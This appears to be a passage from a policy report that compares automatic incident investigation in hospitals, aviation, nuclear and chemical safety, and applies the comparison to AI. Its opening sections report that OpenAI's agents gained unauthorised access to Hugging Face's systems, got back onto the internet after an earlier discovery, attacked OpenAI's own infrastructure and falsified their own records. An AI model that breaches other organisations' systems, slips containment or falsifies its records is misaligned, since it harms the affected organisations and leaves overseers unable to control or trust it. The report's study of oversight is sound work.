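The case for the arrangement is that the review was fast and the reviewers eventually saw a lot. They began work eight days after OpenAI's announcement and published 36 days after it. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. OpenAI planned one visit of about two days, then invited them back twice. The number of transcripts (full records of an agent's actions and reasoning) grew from about 80 to about 1,300. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise "an excellent precedent".

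The wider access changed the findings. The reviewers did not discover until their third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying their own records. On 3 August, they had proposed a broader set of data and offered to proceed without it if they could describe the gap in their report. OpenAI chose that option, saying that the data would take substantial time to assemble. The reviewers then estimated that their transcripts covered a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI checked, put the share at roughly 30%, and invited them back to see a nearly complete set. The reviewers' main leverage was that they could publish this limitation, and a company that cared less about its reputation could have let them publish it instead of widening their access.

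An independent investigation is one in which the company neither selects the investigators nor limits what they examine, and this review did not meet that definition. Its findings still deserve considerable trust on the questions the reviewers could ask, since many of the findings are unflattering to OpenAI and the reviewers described their methods in detail. The terms of the review did more damage by preventing the reviewers from examining other questions than by making these findings less reliable.

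### What officials chose to do

State attorneys general acted first. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama, one of the 15, issued a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

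California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had unusual leverage over OpenAI because he had helped clear its 2025 corporate restructuring under a binding agreement that included security commitments. Bonta said that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. He sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. The state now calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according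 to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and cited the technical and independent reports as evidence of its openness. Bonta's complaint alleges that the full extent of OpenAI's legal violations is unknown because the company has not been transparent. Both sides have an interest in what they say, but the exchange shows that a narrow review can help a company defend itself without resolving the wider dispute.

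US Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September (*Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*, Washington Examiner). METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on 30 September. Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement. But Arnold and Llerena argued that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct.

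These responses mattered, and a court can compel evidence that METR could only request. But they were slow to produce a public explanation. California filed its case almost four months after OpenAI's announcement. A lawsuit is meant to decide whether a company broke the law, and the parties could settle it without anyone explaining why staff let the June run continue. A senator can ask that question, but may not have the technical staff to judge the answer.

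### What an automatic investigation would have changed

If the law had required an independent investigation whenever a developer's agents gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, an inquiry would have opened by 21 July. OpenAI could not have confined it to one main week or seven questions. Investigators could have followed the evidence back to May and forward to the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. They could also have compared the company's account of its decisions with messages and interviews.

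Starting the investigation early would also have helped preserve evidence. In the days after 19 July, OpenAI wiped and reinstalled compromised machines and began rebuilding a whole cluster. This was sensible containment, and the company preserved some material. But if an investigation had already been open, someone outside OpenAI would have had a say in what to copy first.

Such a trigger would not have prevented the breach, because it would have applied only afterwards. A trigger for near misses might have done more. If the discovery of 5 July had obliged OpenAI to notify an outside body within 72 hours, the deadline would have fallen on 8 July, the day the agents got back onto the internet. No investigator could have finished by then. Stopping the attack would probably have required a further rule that kept the evaluations suspended until someone outside the company had looked at the evidence.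 Such a rule goes further than a power to investigate, and it would disrupt evaluations if minor faults often triggered it.

An automatic investigation might also have delayed the information the public did receive. An agency would have had to find people with METR's skills, decide how to protect trade secrets and perhaps deal with OpenAI's lawyers before interviewing any researchers. Employees who talked freely to invited reviewers might have been more guarded with officials. The agency would also have taken time from engineers who were still containing the incident. OpenAI shut down another version of the main model on 29 July, the day the reviewers arrived.

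Much of this delay is avoidable. Arnold and Llerena propose a federal body that could work with outside experts such as METR. It would open investigations only on clear triggers and limit them to the incident. One agency would take priority so that a company did not face overlapping inquiries. Such a body could have sent the same three people to OpenAI in July, published their first findings in August and then investigated the questions that the agreement had excluded. Some of that work may still be possible, because OpenAI moved the main model into restricted storage and did not report deleting it. An investigator with a legal right of access could ask to run it.

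## Sentinel-event rules in hospitals

For thirty years, American hospitals have had to investigate why certain defined events happened, even when managers see no point in it. No rule of this kind applied to OpenAI in July 2026. Hospital staff normally do the investigating, so the record of these rules is good evidence of what an automatic trigger achieves when an organisation investigates itself. England has since tried two alternatives, one that gives hospitals more choice and one that sends outside investigators.

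### What the Joint Commission requires

The Joint Commission is a private nonprofit that accredits healthcare organisations in the United States. Its *Sentinel Event Policy* (2026) defines a sentinel event as one that reaches a patient, does not stem mainly from the patient's illness, and results in death, permanent harm of any severity, or severe harm of any duration.

A list of specific events prevents some arguments about that definition. It includes surgery on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body, an object left inside a patient, the abduction of a patient, a radiotherapy dose more than 25% above the plan, and a fall that breaks a bone. Some of these, such as surgery on the wrong knee, count as sentinel events even if nobody suffers lasting harm. If an organisation is unsure whether an event qualifies, it must presume that the event needs a full analysis.

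The organisation must complete a "comprehensive systematic analysis" and a plan of corrective action within 45 business days, about nine weeks, of the event or of learning about it. The analysis is usually a root cause analysis, in which a small team from several professions reconstructs the sequence of events, interviews the people involved, maps causes and effects, and recommends changes. Under the policy, the team should keep asking why and concentrate on systems rather than individual performance. If a nurse gave the wrong drug, for example, the team should also ask why two drugs in similar vials were on the same shelf. The plan must specify who will make each change and when, and it must include at least one remedy of intermediate strength or better.

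An organisation must analyse a sentinel event but may choose whether to report it to the Joint Commission. If it reports the event, it must submit its analysis and plan, and a specialist judges whether they are thorough, credible and acceptable. The organisation gets another 15 business days if they fall short. Once they are accepted, the organisation normally tracks a measure of success for at least four months. The Joint Commission keeps the documents confidential and generally does not visit the site unless it sees an immediate threat to health or safety.

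An organisation that does not report a sentinel event faces much less scrutiny. Surveyors, who inspect without warning, check that it has a process for responding to sentinel events, but under the policy they must not search for such events or ask about the ones it has reported. If a surveyor learns of an event for which no analysis was completed within 45 days, they can recommend an improvement. Having a sentinel event does not itself affect accreditation, though wilfully failing to respond to one can.

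These terms let hospitals be honest at little risk to themselves, and Kara's proposed safe harbours are meant to do the same for AI companies. But the terms may also leave everyone outside the hospital unable to tell whether the compulsory analysis took place or was any good.

### What the annual counts can and cannot tell

The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025) counts 1,575 reports in 2024, 12% more than in 2023. Of these events, 332 ended in death and 772 in severe harm. Almost half, 776, were falls. Reporting is voluntary, so the review warns against using the figures to judge how common such events are. The total is low for an accreditor of more than 23,000 organisations and programmes, at about one report a year for every 15 of them.

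Nearly all the reports now come from the organisations themselves. The others come from patients and their families, current or former employees, and anonymous sources, according to the Joint Commission's *Now available*, a notice about the 2023 data. Reports from these other sources fell from 285 in 2013 to 15 in 2024, and the figures don't show why. As a result, the database consists almost entirely of events that hospitals chose to disclose, and it can contain little about hospitals that prefer not to disclose them.

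The counts also depend heavily on definitions. Until 2024, a patient's suicide counted if it happened in hospital or within 72 hours of discharge. The Joint Commission then extended the period to seven days and added people in several intensive outpatient and residential programmes. Reports of suicide rose from 71 in 2023 to 122 in 2024. About 16 of the deaths came four to seven days after discharge, and another 22 involved people enrolled in outpatient programmes. The wider definition could therefore account for about 38 of the 51 additional reports.

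The suicide rule requires a hospital to analyze any suicide that follows a recent discharge, whether or not the hospital contributed to the death. The Joint Commission notes that in a few of the reported suicides, the analysis could not identify any causal or contributing factor. The hospitals could not have known this without doing the analysis.

From January 2027, the Joint Commission and National Quality Forum's *Aligning Patient Safety Event Reporting* (2026) replaces the list with 28 "serious reportable events" and three events involving violence against staff. The National Quality Forum, an affiliate of the Joint Commission, has kept its own list of such events since 2002. Nine of the 28 events count "regardless of the outcome", including wrong-site surgery, fertility treatment with the wrong donor's sperm or egg, and a suicide attempt within seven days of discharge. The National Quality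 Forum's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that these nine include near misses because any occurrence points to a weakness that could seriously harm someone.

The other 19 count only if the harm was serious and "largely preventable". The second condition is an awkward trigger for an investigation, because a large part of an investigation's purpose is to find out whether anyone could have prevented the harm. The National Quality Forum softens this condition by asking only whether the event was probably avoidable under accepted standards of care. Even so, a hospital that considers a death unavoidable has a reason not to investigate further.

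### Minnesota makes reporting compulsory too

Many Americans know the events on the National Quality Forum's list as "never events", because they should never happen. More than 30 states and the District of Columbia have laws, regulations or policies about reporting them. Minnesota requires every hospital and licensed outpatient surgical centre, except federal hospitals, to report 29 kinds of event to the state and conduct a root cause analysis of each event, according to the Minnesota Department of Health's *Adverse Health Events Chartbook* (2026). The state also publishes figures for each facility.

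Minnesota's facilities reported 589 events in the latest 12-month reporting year, down from 624 the year before. Events over a period of about 15 months included 26 deaths and 309 serious injuries. Minnesota has less than 2% of the American population, but its total is more than a third of the Joint Commission's. The two lists of reportable events differ, which exaggerates the contrast. Pressure ulcers are the largest category in Minnesota, which also counts lost tissue samples. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that voluntary reporting misses many events.

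Compulsory analysis has not stopped familiar failures from recurring. The Minnesota Department of Health describes a continuing trend of falls among patients whose care plans called for a bed or chair alarm that was not in place. It also found that staff had become less rigorous about counting surgical items, a routine meant to keep them from leaving anything inside a patient. Hospitals already know these causes, so another root cause analysis of a fall without the required alarm will probably repeat a known finding.

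Pennsylvania collects far more reports than Minnesota. Its hospitals and other facilities filed 326,672 in 2025, including reports of events without unexpected injury. That is too many to analyse individually in depth, but a collection of that size can reveal patterns that no single hospital would notice. Minnesota can require an analysis of every reported event because its list of reportable events is short.

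### Most harm never reaches an investigation

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has tested how much patient harm hospitals record. It independently identified harm in national samples of patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. It then asked the hospitals whether their own systems contained those events.

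HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) examined harm to patients discharged in October 2008. All the hospitals had incident reporting systems, but these captured only an estimated 14% of harmful events. Another 61% were events that staff did not consider reportable, and the remaining 25% were of kinds that staff commonly reported but had not reported in these cases. According to a summary of the findings, *Tracking Adverse Events* (Levy, 2012), hospitals investigated 28 of 40 reported events and changed a policy after five.

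The watchdog repeated the review with patients discharged in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 harm events in 2023. Their systems had captured 94 of the events, about 35%, and missed 49%, while the rest were unclear. The 35% is not directly comparable with the earlier 14% because the later review also counted other surveillance systems, such as reviews of medical records.

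Hospitals were no more likely to capture more serious events than those that caused temporary harm. They missed events for reasons similar to those in 2012. In 46% of the missed cases, staff did not consider what had happened to be harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm, which can leave events uncaptured even when no one means to hide them.

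Hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48 captured events about which the watchdog had enough information, and had made improvements after 11. According to Fierce Healthcare, hospitals said they had not investigated other events because the harm was not preventable, because they already knew the cause and had fixed it, or because the harm was a known risk of the treatment. AI developers could easily give the same reasons. A company might correctly call a chatbot's dangerous advice a known limitation of language models without learning why the model gave that advice to that person.

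Most of the harm in these samples was probably less serious than a sentinel event, so the figures do not show how often hospitals ignore the Joint Commission's policy. HHS OIG's companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, comes closer to measuring compliance with a legal duty. It found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside authority, and that the hospitals had reported five. Fifteen is a small number, but the hospitals already had all of these events in their own records.

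HHS OIG, the health department's watchdog, recommended that the agency that runs Medicare make inspectors prioritise checking whether hospitals track and analyse harm. The agency neither agreed nor disagreed, and HHS OIG closed the recommendation in November 2025 without any action having been taken. A legislature that copies the hospital model for AI would need to assign someone to look for unreported incidents, because otherwise the companies that notice the fewest incidents will appear to be the safest.

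### Why the analyses often change little

Even when a hospital completes an analysis, the remedies are often weak. One American academic medical centre carried out 302 root cause analyses over eight years. Only 106 of them proposed solutions, 731 in all. The most common were training (20%), changes of process (19.6%) and reinforcement of existing policy (15.2%). Training and reminders rely on tired people remembering them, so they are weaker than physical safeguards such as a connector that cannot fit the wrong tube. The same types of event, including surgical items left inside patients, kept recurring despite repeated analyses.

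These results come from a single hospital, and nobody knows how many more events would have occurred without the analyses. But a plausible explanation for the pattern is that teams have little time or money and often lack the authority to redesign equipment or change staffing, so they recommend measures that are usually within their power, such as training sessions.

Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) argue in *The problem with root cause analysis* that healthcare took the method from high-risk industries and applied it widely without paying enough attention to what had made it work there or adapting it enough to medicine. As a result, they say, its potential has not been fully realised and organisations keep forgetting what they have learned. *Investigating the investigations*, a study of senior Australian health leaders, similarly observes that inpatient suicides and wrong-site operations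 continue in Australia despite strict oversight.

Part of the problem with root cause analysis is its name, which implies that each event has one root cause. *What are the experiences of team members involved in root cause analysis?* quotes a criticism that the method looks for a "single root cause based on a simple linear narrative" when several causes may have interacted. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of the literature on community mental health services, finds this objection especially strong for suicide. It cites work arguing that investigators in mental health rarely find a root cause and that the method is poorly suited to rare and complex events.

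That criticism applies to a death after long conversations with a chatbot. The person may have been ill, isolated, in debt and recently off medication, as well as talking to the model every night. An investigator who has to name a single cause will tend either to blame the model for everything or to clear it. Investigators could more usefully ask what the model did at each point where a different response might have helped. They can answer that without deciding how much of the death to attribute to the model.

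### England's two experiments

England has tried giving hospitals more choice about what to investigate and, for some births, taking the investigation away from them.

Under the Serious Incident Framework of 2015, NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, had to investigate any incident that was serious enough to meet a threshold, normally within 60 working days. Staff spent time arguing about whether incidents met the threshold and then producing root cause analyses by the deadline. NHS England came to believe that trusts were completing too many investigations of uneven quality and learning too little from them.

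Its replacement, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework of 2022, sets no general threshold for investigation. Each trust reviews its record of incidents and publishes a plan that states which kinds it will investigate in depth and which it will handle by quicker methods, such as a team discussion soon afterwards. A trust that already understands why its patients fall can skip the next full investigation and spend the time fixing the problem. Minnesota's hospitals cannot do this, because they must analyse every missing bed alarm that leads to a reportable fall.

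When the framework began, NHS England still required trusts to investigate never events, deaths that were more likely than not due to problems in care, and deaths of patients detained under the Mental Health Act if there was reason to link them to such problems. Some other deaths, such as those in custody, go to outside bodies. For every compulsory category except never events, a trust must judge its own care before it investigates, so a trust that is slow to recognise its failings could miss both the patterns in its plan and the deaths it is required to investigate.

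The change would be better judged by whether trusts carry out more of their planned remedies and whether the same harm recurs less often than by the number of investigations. A fall in that number would not indicate failure, because reducing it was part of the aim.

For the most serious harm around birth, England took the opposite course. In 2018 the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, a national body, began investigating cases that met fixed criteria, in place of the trust's own investigation. The programme moved to the Care Quality Commission, the health regulator, in 2023. It covers babies born after at least 37 weeks of pregnancy, following labour, who:

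- were alive when labour began but were stillborn;
- died within the first week; or
- had a potentially severe brain injury diagnosed in the first week.

The programme also covers certain deaths of mothers during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end. The trust must refer every such case, whatever it thinks of its own care. The programme carries out several hundred investigations a year, so automatic outside investigation is feasible at that scale when the criteria are narrow.

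Because a brain injury can take days to confirm, the criteria also counted any baby whom doctors had treated with therapeutic cooling, which lowers the body temperature to protect the brain. Doctors have to begin cooling within hours of birth, before they know how badly the baby is hurt, and many cooled babies turn out to have no apparent injury. The investigators later stopped routinely pursuing cases with no apparent injury unless the family or the trust had concerns.

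Using cooling as the first signal and a scan a few days later to show which cases need a full investigation is a good way to handle false alarms. Cooling suits this role because it is easy to observe and hard to dispute. A worried family can still ask for a full investigation, so the decision is not left entirely to professionals. An AI trigger based on unauthorised access to another company's systems could work similarly. Investigators could close the case after a first inquiry if the cause proved trivial and the other company did not object.

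### What carries over to AI

Existing rules already apply in part to AI incidents in hospitals. The Joint Commission's list for 2027 includes serious harm from a medical device that works other than as intended, which could cover some AI products. In Minnesota, electronic health records or other technology played a role in a quarter of reported medication errors. But a hospital's team can usually examine only how its staff used the software. If a diagnostic model misses tumours because of its training data, the developer has the evidence. In August 2026, ECRI (2026), a patient safety nonprofit, announced that it was expanding its problem reporting network to capture and investigate AI errors in patient care. A network that collects reports from many hospitals is more likely than any single hospital to detect repeated failures of the same product.

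Outside hospitals, the first difficulty is finding out that someone has been harmed. A hospital patient has a chart, a known care team and usually a record of the outcome. When a chatbot user dies, the company may see only an inactive account and may not know the user's real name. The Joint Commission and National Quality Forum apply their list to "patient encounters", which can take place by telephone, email or video but must involve a healthcare setting. A man at home who tells a general-purpose chatbot that he wants to die is not in a patient encounter. A rule covering the deaths of chatbot users would have to accept reports from families, doctors and coroners, because most of these deaths would be missed if only the company had to report them.

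Investigators of a death linked to a chatbot might have better records than hospital investigators do. A chatbot's log can preserve every word of the exchange, while a hospital chart contains only what busy staff wrote down, often hours later. If the company had kept the full log, investigators could use it to check the company's account line by line.

The seven-day rule for suicides is harder to copy for chatbots. It works in hospitals because discharge happens on a known date and relatively few people are discharged in any week. Many people use a chatbot every day, so almost any death among them would fall within a week of their last conversation. A popular chatbot has so many users that thousands must die of ordinary causes within a week of using it. Timing alone would catch far too many deaths, so a trigger would need another sign as well, such as talk of suicide in the conversations.

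The requirement for at least one reasonably strong remedy would transfer more easily. AI developers have weak remedies comparable to a hospital's training session, such as a new warning in the terms of use or another line in the model's instructions. Unlike a hospital, they can also change the product for every user at once. A rule could require at least one change to the model or its safeguards after a serious incident, or a written explanation of why none would help. Since a retrained model may fail in new ways, the developer should also have to measure whether the repair works, as hospitals that report to the Joint Commission normally do for four months.

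## Mandatory investigation of transport, nuclear and chemical accidents

When an airliner crashes, people who work for neither the airline nor the manufacturer must investigate, whether or not the government wants an investigation, while hospitals mostly investigate their own accidents. American nuclear regulators follow a graded version of the airliner rule, in which the response depends on how serious the event is. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a small federal agency, has a similar duty for chemical accidents but has never had enough money to carry it out in full.

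### The international rule for aircraft

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, defines an accident mainly by its result. The definitions appear in BAAI's *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, a page from Malta's air accident investigators. An accident must happen between the time anyone boards an aircraft intending to fly and the time everyone has left it, and it must have one of three results:

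- the aircraft, a part of it or its jet blast kills or seriously injures someone;
- the aircraft suffers damage or structural failure that weakens it or impairs its flight, and would normally need a major repair;
- the aircraft is missing or completely inaccessible.

An official can usually tell within hours whether an event qualifies, without knowing what went wrong. But the definition excludes injuries from natural causes and injuries that people inflict on themselves or each other, so an AI rule that copied this exclusion would not cover suicides linked to chatbots.

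An aviation accident can require investigation even if nobody dies. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries, but the event qualified as an accident because of the damage to the aircraft. Investigators found that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025).

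A "serious incident" is one whose circumstances indicate that an accident nearly occurred. It differs from an accident only in the result, so investigators can still examine an event when luck prevented an accident. The category is harder to apply than "accident" because people can disagree about how close two aircraft came to colliding, so Annex 13 includes a list of examples.

The state where the event happened must investigate every aircraft accident, and any serious incident involving an aircraft heavier than 2,250 kg. The investigation's sole objective is to prevent future accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The investigators must be independent of the country's aviation regulator. They should publish a final report within 12 months if they can, and otherwise a progress statement on each anniversary of the event.

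According to IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the airlines' trade association, other countries can ask in writing to take over the investigation if the state does nothing. These are the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed or built, or where its operator is based. If they get no reply within 30 days, they should go ahead. A state's failure to reply therefore leads to an investigation, which is not the case under mandatory referral.

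Governments still break these rules, and no international body can force them to comply. Airlines have complained that governments publish final reports on only about half of accidents.

Regulation 996/2010 made the standards directly binding law in the European Union. Each member state must have a permanent investigation authority, independent of regulators and airlines, which must investigate every accident or serious incident involving aircraft under EU safety rules. The authority decides how extensive each investigation should be based on the safety lessons it expects to learn. In 2018 EU lawmakers restored some discretion over whether to investigate, but only for a category they defined in advance. The authority may now skip some events involving light aircraft or small drones if nobody died or was seriously injured.

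### How the NTSB investigates every crash

Under 49 U.S.C. 1131, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) must investigate every civil aviation accident in the country but can choose which highway crashes to investigate.

The agency is small for this workload. According to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025), it had 412 employees in June 2025, down from a high of 445 the year before, and requested $145 million to respond to more than 1,300 new accidents a year. In 2025 it completed 1,436 reports, of which 1,357 concerned aviation and 79 concerned roads, railways, ships and pipelines.

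The National Transportation Safety Board manages its caseload by varying the depth of its investigations. The statute requires it to investigate "in detail the Board prescribes", so a short inquiry can satisfy the law. Of the agency's 1,436 reports in 2025, its politically appointed board members adopted only 18 themselves and left the rest to staff. Investigators traveled to 166 aviation accidents, about one for every eight aviation reports. When a small plane runs off a grass runway and nobody is badly hurt, an investigator may never leave the office, and may rely on the pilot's written account, photographs and whatever inspectors from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) collect.

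The aviation office's 2025 budget was about $39 million, or roughly $29,000 per report, not counting laboratories and central management. Most reports must cost far less, because a few large investigations account for so much of the work.

Only six of the 1,357 aviation reports led to new formal recommendations, 39 in all. The others may still have been useful. The NTSB also counts 320 aviation "safety actions", improvements that its work brought about without a formal recommendation, and a complete set of records lets researchers look for patterns across many small crashes. Even so, a legislature could not expect every automatic investigation to produce a reform.

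The largest cases usually take longer than a year. The report on the Alaska Airlines panel took more than 17 months. The NTSB spent almost 20 months investigating the container ship *Dali*, which brought down a bridge in Baltimore in March 2024 and killed six construction workers.

The NTSB investigates highway crashes selectively because around 40,000 people die on American roads each year, too many for it to investigate every crash. Selection also lets it choose crashes that raise new questions. It has investigated several involving Tesla's Autopilot without being required to, so a mandate isn't always necessary when an agency has the expertise and will to investigate. The Autopilot investigations are among the few independent government investigations into the role of an AI system in a death.

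The NTSB has a broad duty to investigate railway accidents and does not fully meet it. Its annual report includes an appendix of about 20 pages listing the required railway and pipeline investigations it did not complete. Most of those pages cover freight-train accidents that killed nobody but caused damage above a reporting limit. Investigators would probably learn little from these accidents, but the law makes no exception for them. Because the NTSB publishes the list, Congress can see the shortfall and choose whether to pay for the missing investigations or narrow the duty.

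### How nuclear regulators size an investigation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, decides how to respond to an event partly by calculating how close it came to disaster. Management Directive 8.3, revised in May 2023, divides this decision into two steps (NRC, 2023).

Staff first compare the event with a list that includes operation outside the plant's design limits, the loss of a safety function, unexpected interactions between systems, repeated failures of safety equipment and concerns about the operator's performance. The list also has a catch-all for events that are unusually complex or poorly understood, which partly answers the objection that no one can list every kind of event in advance.

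If a reactor event meets any of these criteria, analysts estimate its conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the event would have damaged the reactor core, given which equipment was working at the time. The result indicates one or two responses.

| Estimated chance of core damage | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | No additional inspection |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | No additional inspection, or a special inspection |
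| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Special inspection or augmented inspection team |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Augmented inspection team or incident investigation team |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Incident investigation team |

A special inspection may involve a single inspector, who may have worked on the same plant before. An incident investigation team is much more independent. A senior manager leads experts who, as far as possible, have had no significant part in licensing or inspecting the plant. The team must consider whether the NRC's own actions before and during the event were adequate, and it normally has 45 days to report.

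The bands overlap so that managers can allow for uncertainty in the estimate. Even the top band is guidance, since the NRC's executive director for operations decides whether to send an incident investigation team. But in practice it is close to a rebuttable default, because officials who decide against a team have to explain why. Under the NRC's *Reactive Inspection Decision Basis for Power Reactors* (2023), a manual for applying the directive, staff must complete a form with remarks on each criterion, generally within seven days of the event.

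One completed form concerns an accident at the Clinton plant in Illinois on 14 November 2025. One transformer was out of service for maintenance when a contract worker entered the equipment of a second transformer and was electrocuted. The plant's vital safety circuits lost outside power for about 40 hours. All three emergency diesel generators started as designed, and the reactor stayed at 99% power.

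The event met one of the eight criteria on the form, the loss of a safety function. An analyst then modelled 40 hours without outside power and estimated a 1.77 in 10 million chance of core damage. Assuming higher failure rates for the generators did not push the estimate over the threshold. The result fell in the lowest band, so the NRC sent no extra team and left the follow-up to its routine inspectors (the NRC's *MD 8.3 Evaluation Decision Documentation for Reactive Inspection* (2025)).

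The worker's death did not meet the NRC's criterion for fatalities because no nuclear material was involved. This is reasonable for a nuclear regulator, since workplace safety inspectors normally handle electrocutions at work. The form is less convincing about the cause. In one place the staff wrote that nobody yet understood why the worker had entered the equipment, and in another that "the cause was well understood". They may have meant that only the electrical cause was clear. Outsiders can notice this discrepancy only because the NRC published the form. The NRC inspector general's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Processes* recommended that staff complete these forms fully and publish the decisions whenever possible.

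The calculation can also look more objective than it is. In August 2020 a violent storm cut off all outside power to the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, which depended on two diesel generators for about a day. Debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water supply, and operators had to bypass the strainer. The NRC made its decision under the directive the next day and recorded its follow-up in an ordinary inspection report, which listed no violations that were more than minor. According to the NRC's *Public Meeting to Share Risk Insights* (2021), the agency's files include a formal staff objection to the decision.

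Seven months after the storm, the NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) put the chance of core damage at 8 in 10,000, well inside the band for an augmented or incident investigation team. A preliminary version, written before the plant's owner and an industry group commented, had put it at 1 in 1,000, the edge of the top band. The estimate would have been almost ten times higher without the assumption that portable emergency pumps and generators could help. The inspectors may still have been right that the operators responded well, because the risk came largely from the plant's design. But officials have to choose a team within days, while a careful estimate can take months and can shift by a whole band when one assumption changes.

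The estimate also depends on what the operator tells the regulator. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Coverup of 2023 Quad Cities Accident Confirms Independent Nuclear Power Oversight Needed*, a senior operator at the Quad Cities plant lied for 10 days about why water had drained down, and inaccurate records then led the NRC to misjudge the event's severity. The group has long criticized the NRC, but it says the agency's own investigation confirmed six violations.

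Where the NRC cannot easily calculate a risk, it uses fixed criteria alone. For radioactive materials outside reactors, for example, staff should consider an incident investigation team if someone receives five times the legal limit of radiation. Nobody has a model of AI disasters comparable to the NRC's models of reactors, so an AI rule could use fixed criteria much more easily than a risk calculation.

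### A broad duty and a small budget

Congress created the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board in 1990, and it began work in 1998. By law, the board must investigate, or have someone else investigate, any accidental chemical release that causes a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage, and must report the cause to the public. As written, this requirement is almost as strict as the aviation rule.

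The board's budget, however, has been about $14 million a year, a tenth of the NTSB's. It opens only a handful of full investigations each year, though companies have reported hundreds of qualifying releases since 2020. By 2022, more than a dozen of the investigations it had opened were overdue, and its final report on a 2018 refinery explosion in Superior, Wisconsin, took over four and a half years. The board later cleared this backlog, which suggests that management was part of the problem, but the backlog did not include the accidents it had never taken up.

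For most of its history the board had no reliable list of those accidents. The 1990 law required it to write a rule making companies report releases, but it did so only in 2020, after environmental groups sued and a federal court set a deadline. Until then it relied on news reports and on alerts that companies sent to other agencies. Companies now have eight hours to report a qualifying release.

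The NTSB and the chemical board both have more accidents than they can investigate thoroughly. The NTSB does a little work on nearly all of its aviation cases, while the chemical board has traditionally investigated a few accidents in depth and the rest not at all. In 2025, 27 years after it opened, the chemical board began publishing volumes of short summaries of reported accidents, including many it had not fully investigated. These summaries give it something like the NTSB's briefest level of investigation.

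A small agency is also easy to abolish. In 2025 the White House proposed to stop funding the board and close it by the end of September 2026, though appropriators in Congress moved to keep it open. A legislature that creates a duty to investigate AI incidents can't guarantee that later legislatures will fund it. It could at least require the investigator to list publicly every qualifying case it did not investigate, as the NTSB does for railways, so that people could see the effect of a funding cut.

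### What the Washington collision report could not settle

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet operating for American Airlines collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The NTSB's investigation was automatic. On 7 March, 37 days after the collision and before its final report, the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations about the helicopter route that crossed the approach to one of the runways. The Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately.

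The investigators held a three-day public hearing that summer. They finished about a year after the accident, which was fast for one so complex, and issued 74 findings and 50 recommendations.

Congress then disagreed about which recommendations to enact. The Senate had already passed the ROTOR Act, which would require many more aircraft to carry equipment showing pilots the traffic around them. The NTSB had recommended this equipment for well over a decade. In February 2026 the bill failed to win the two-thirds majority it needed in the House under an expedited procedure, after the Pentagon withdrew its support over cost and security. Senior House members were promoting a different bill, which the NTSB's chairwoman thought too weak.

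An investigator can inform such a dispute but cannot resolve it. The NTSB has no power to regulate. The Department of Transportation must reply to NTSB recommendations within 90 days, and EU law sets the same deadline for recipients of European investigators' recommendations, but in both cases the recipient may refuse. Even so, the NTSB reports that recipients carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed since 1967. That figure excludes open recommendations and doesn't show how long the changes took.

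The collision also exposed a weakness in the triggers for investigation. The NTSB found that between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within about a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, and much closer in 85 of those cases. The FAA already held the data, but most of the encounters would have looked routine individually, and no rule required an investigation when they became frequent. A trigger that counts repeated minor events might have prompted an inquiry before anyone died. A similar trigger could apply to AI agents that repeatedly get around small restrictions without doing much harm.

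### How much credit automatic investigation deserves

Flying on a large airline is very safe. Before the Washington collision, American passenger airlines had gone almost 16 years without a major fatal crash. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the rule that every accident is investigated, because much else changed over the same decades. Jet engines became more reliable, simulators improved training, airlines taught crews to challenge a captain's mistakes, and regulators tightened their standards.

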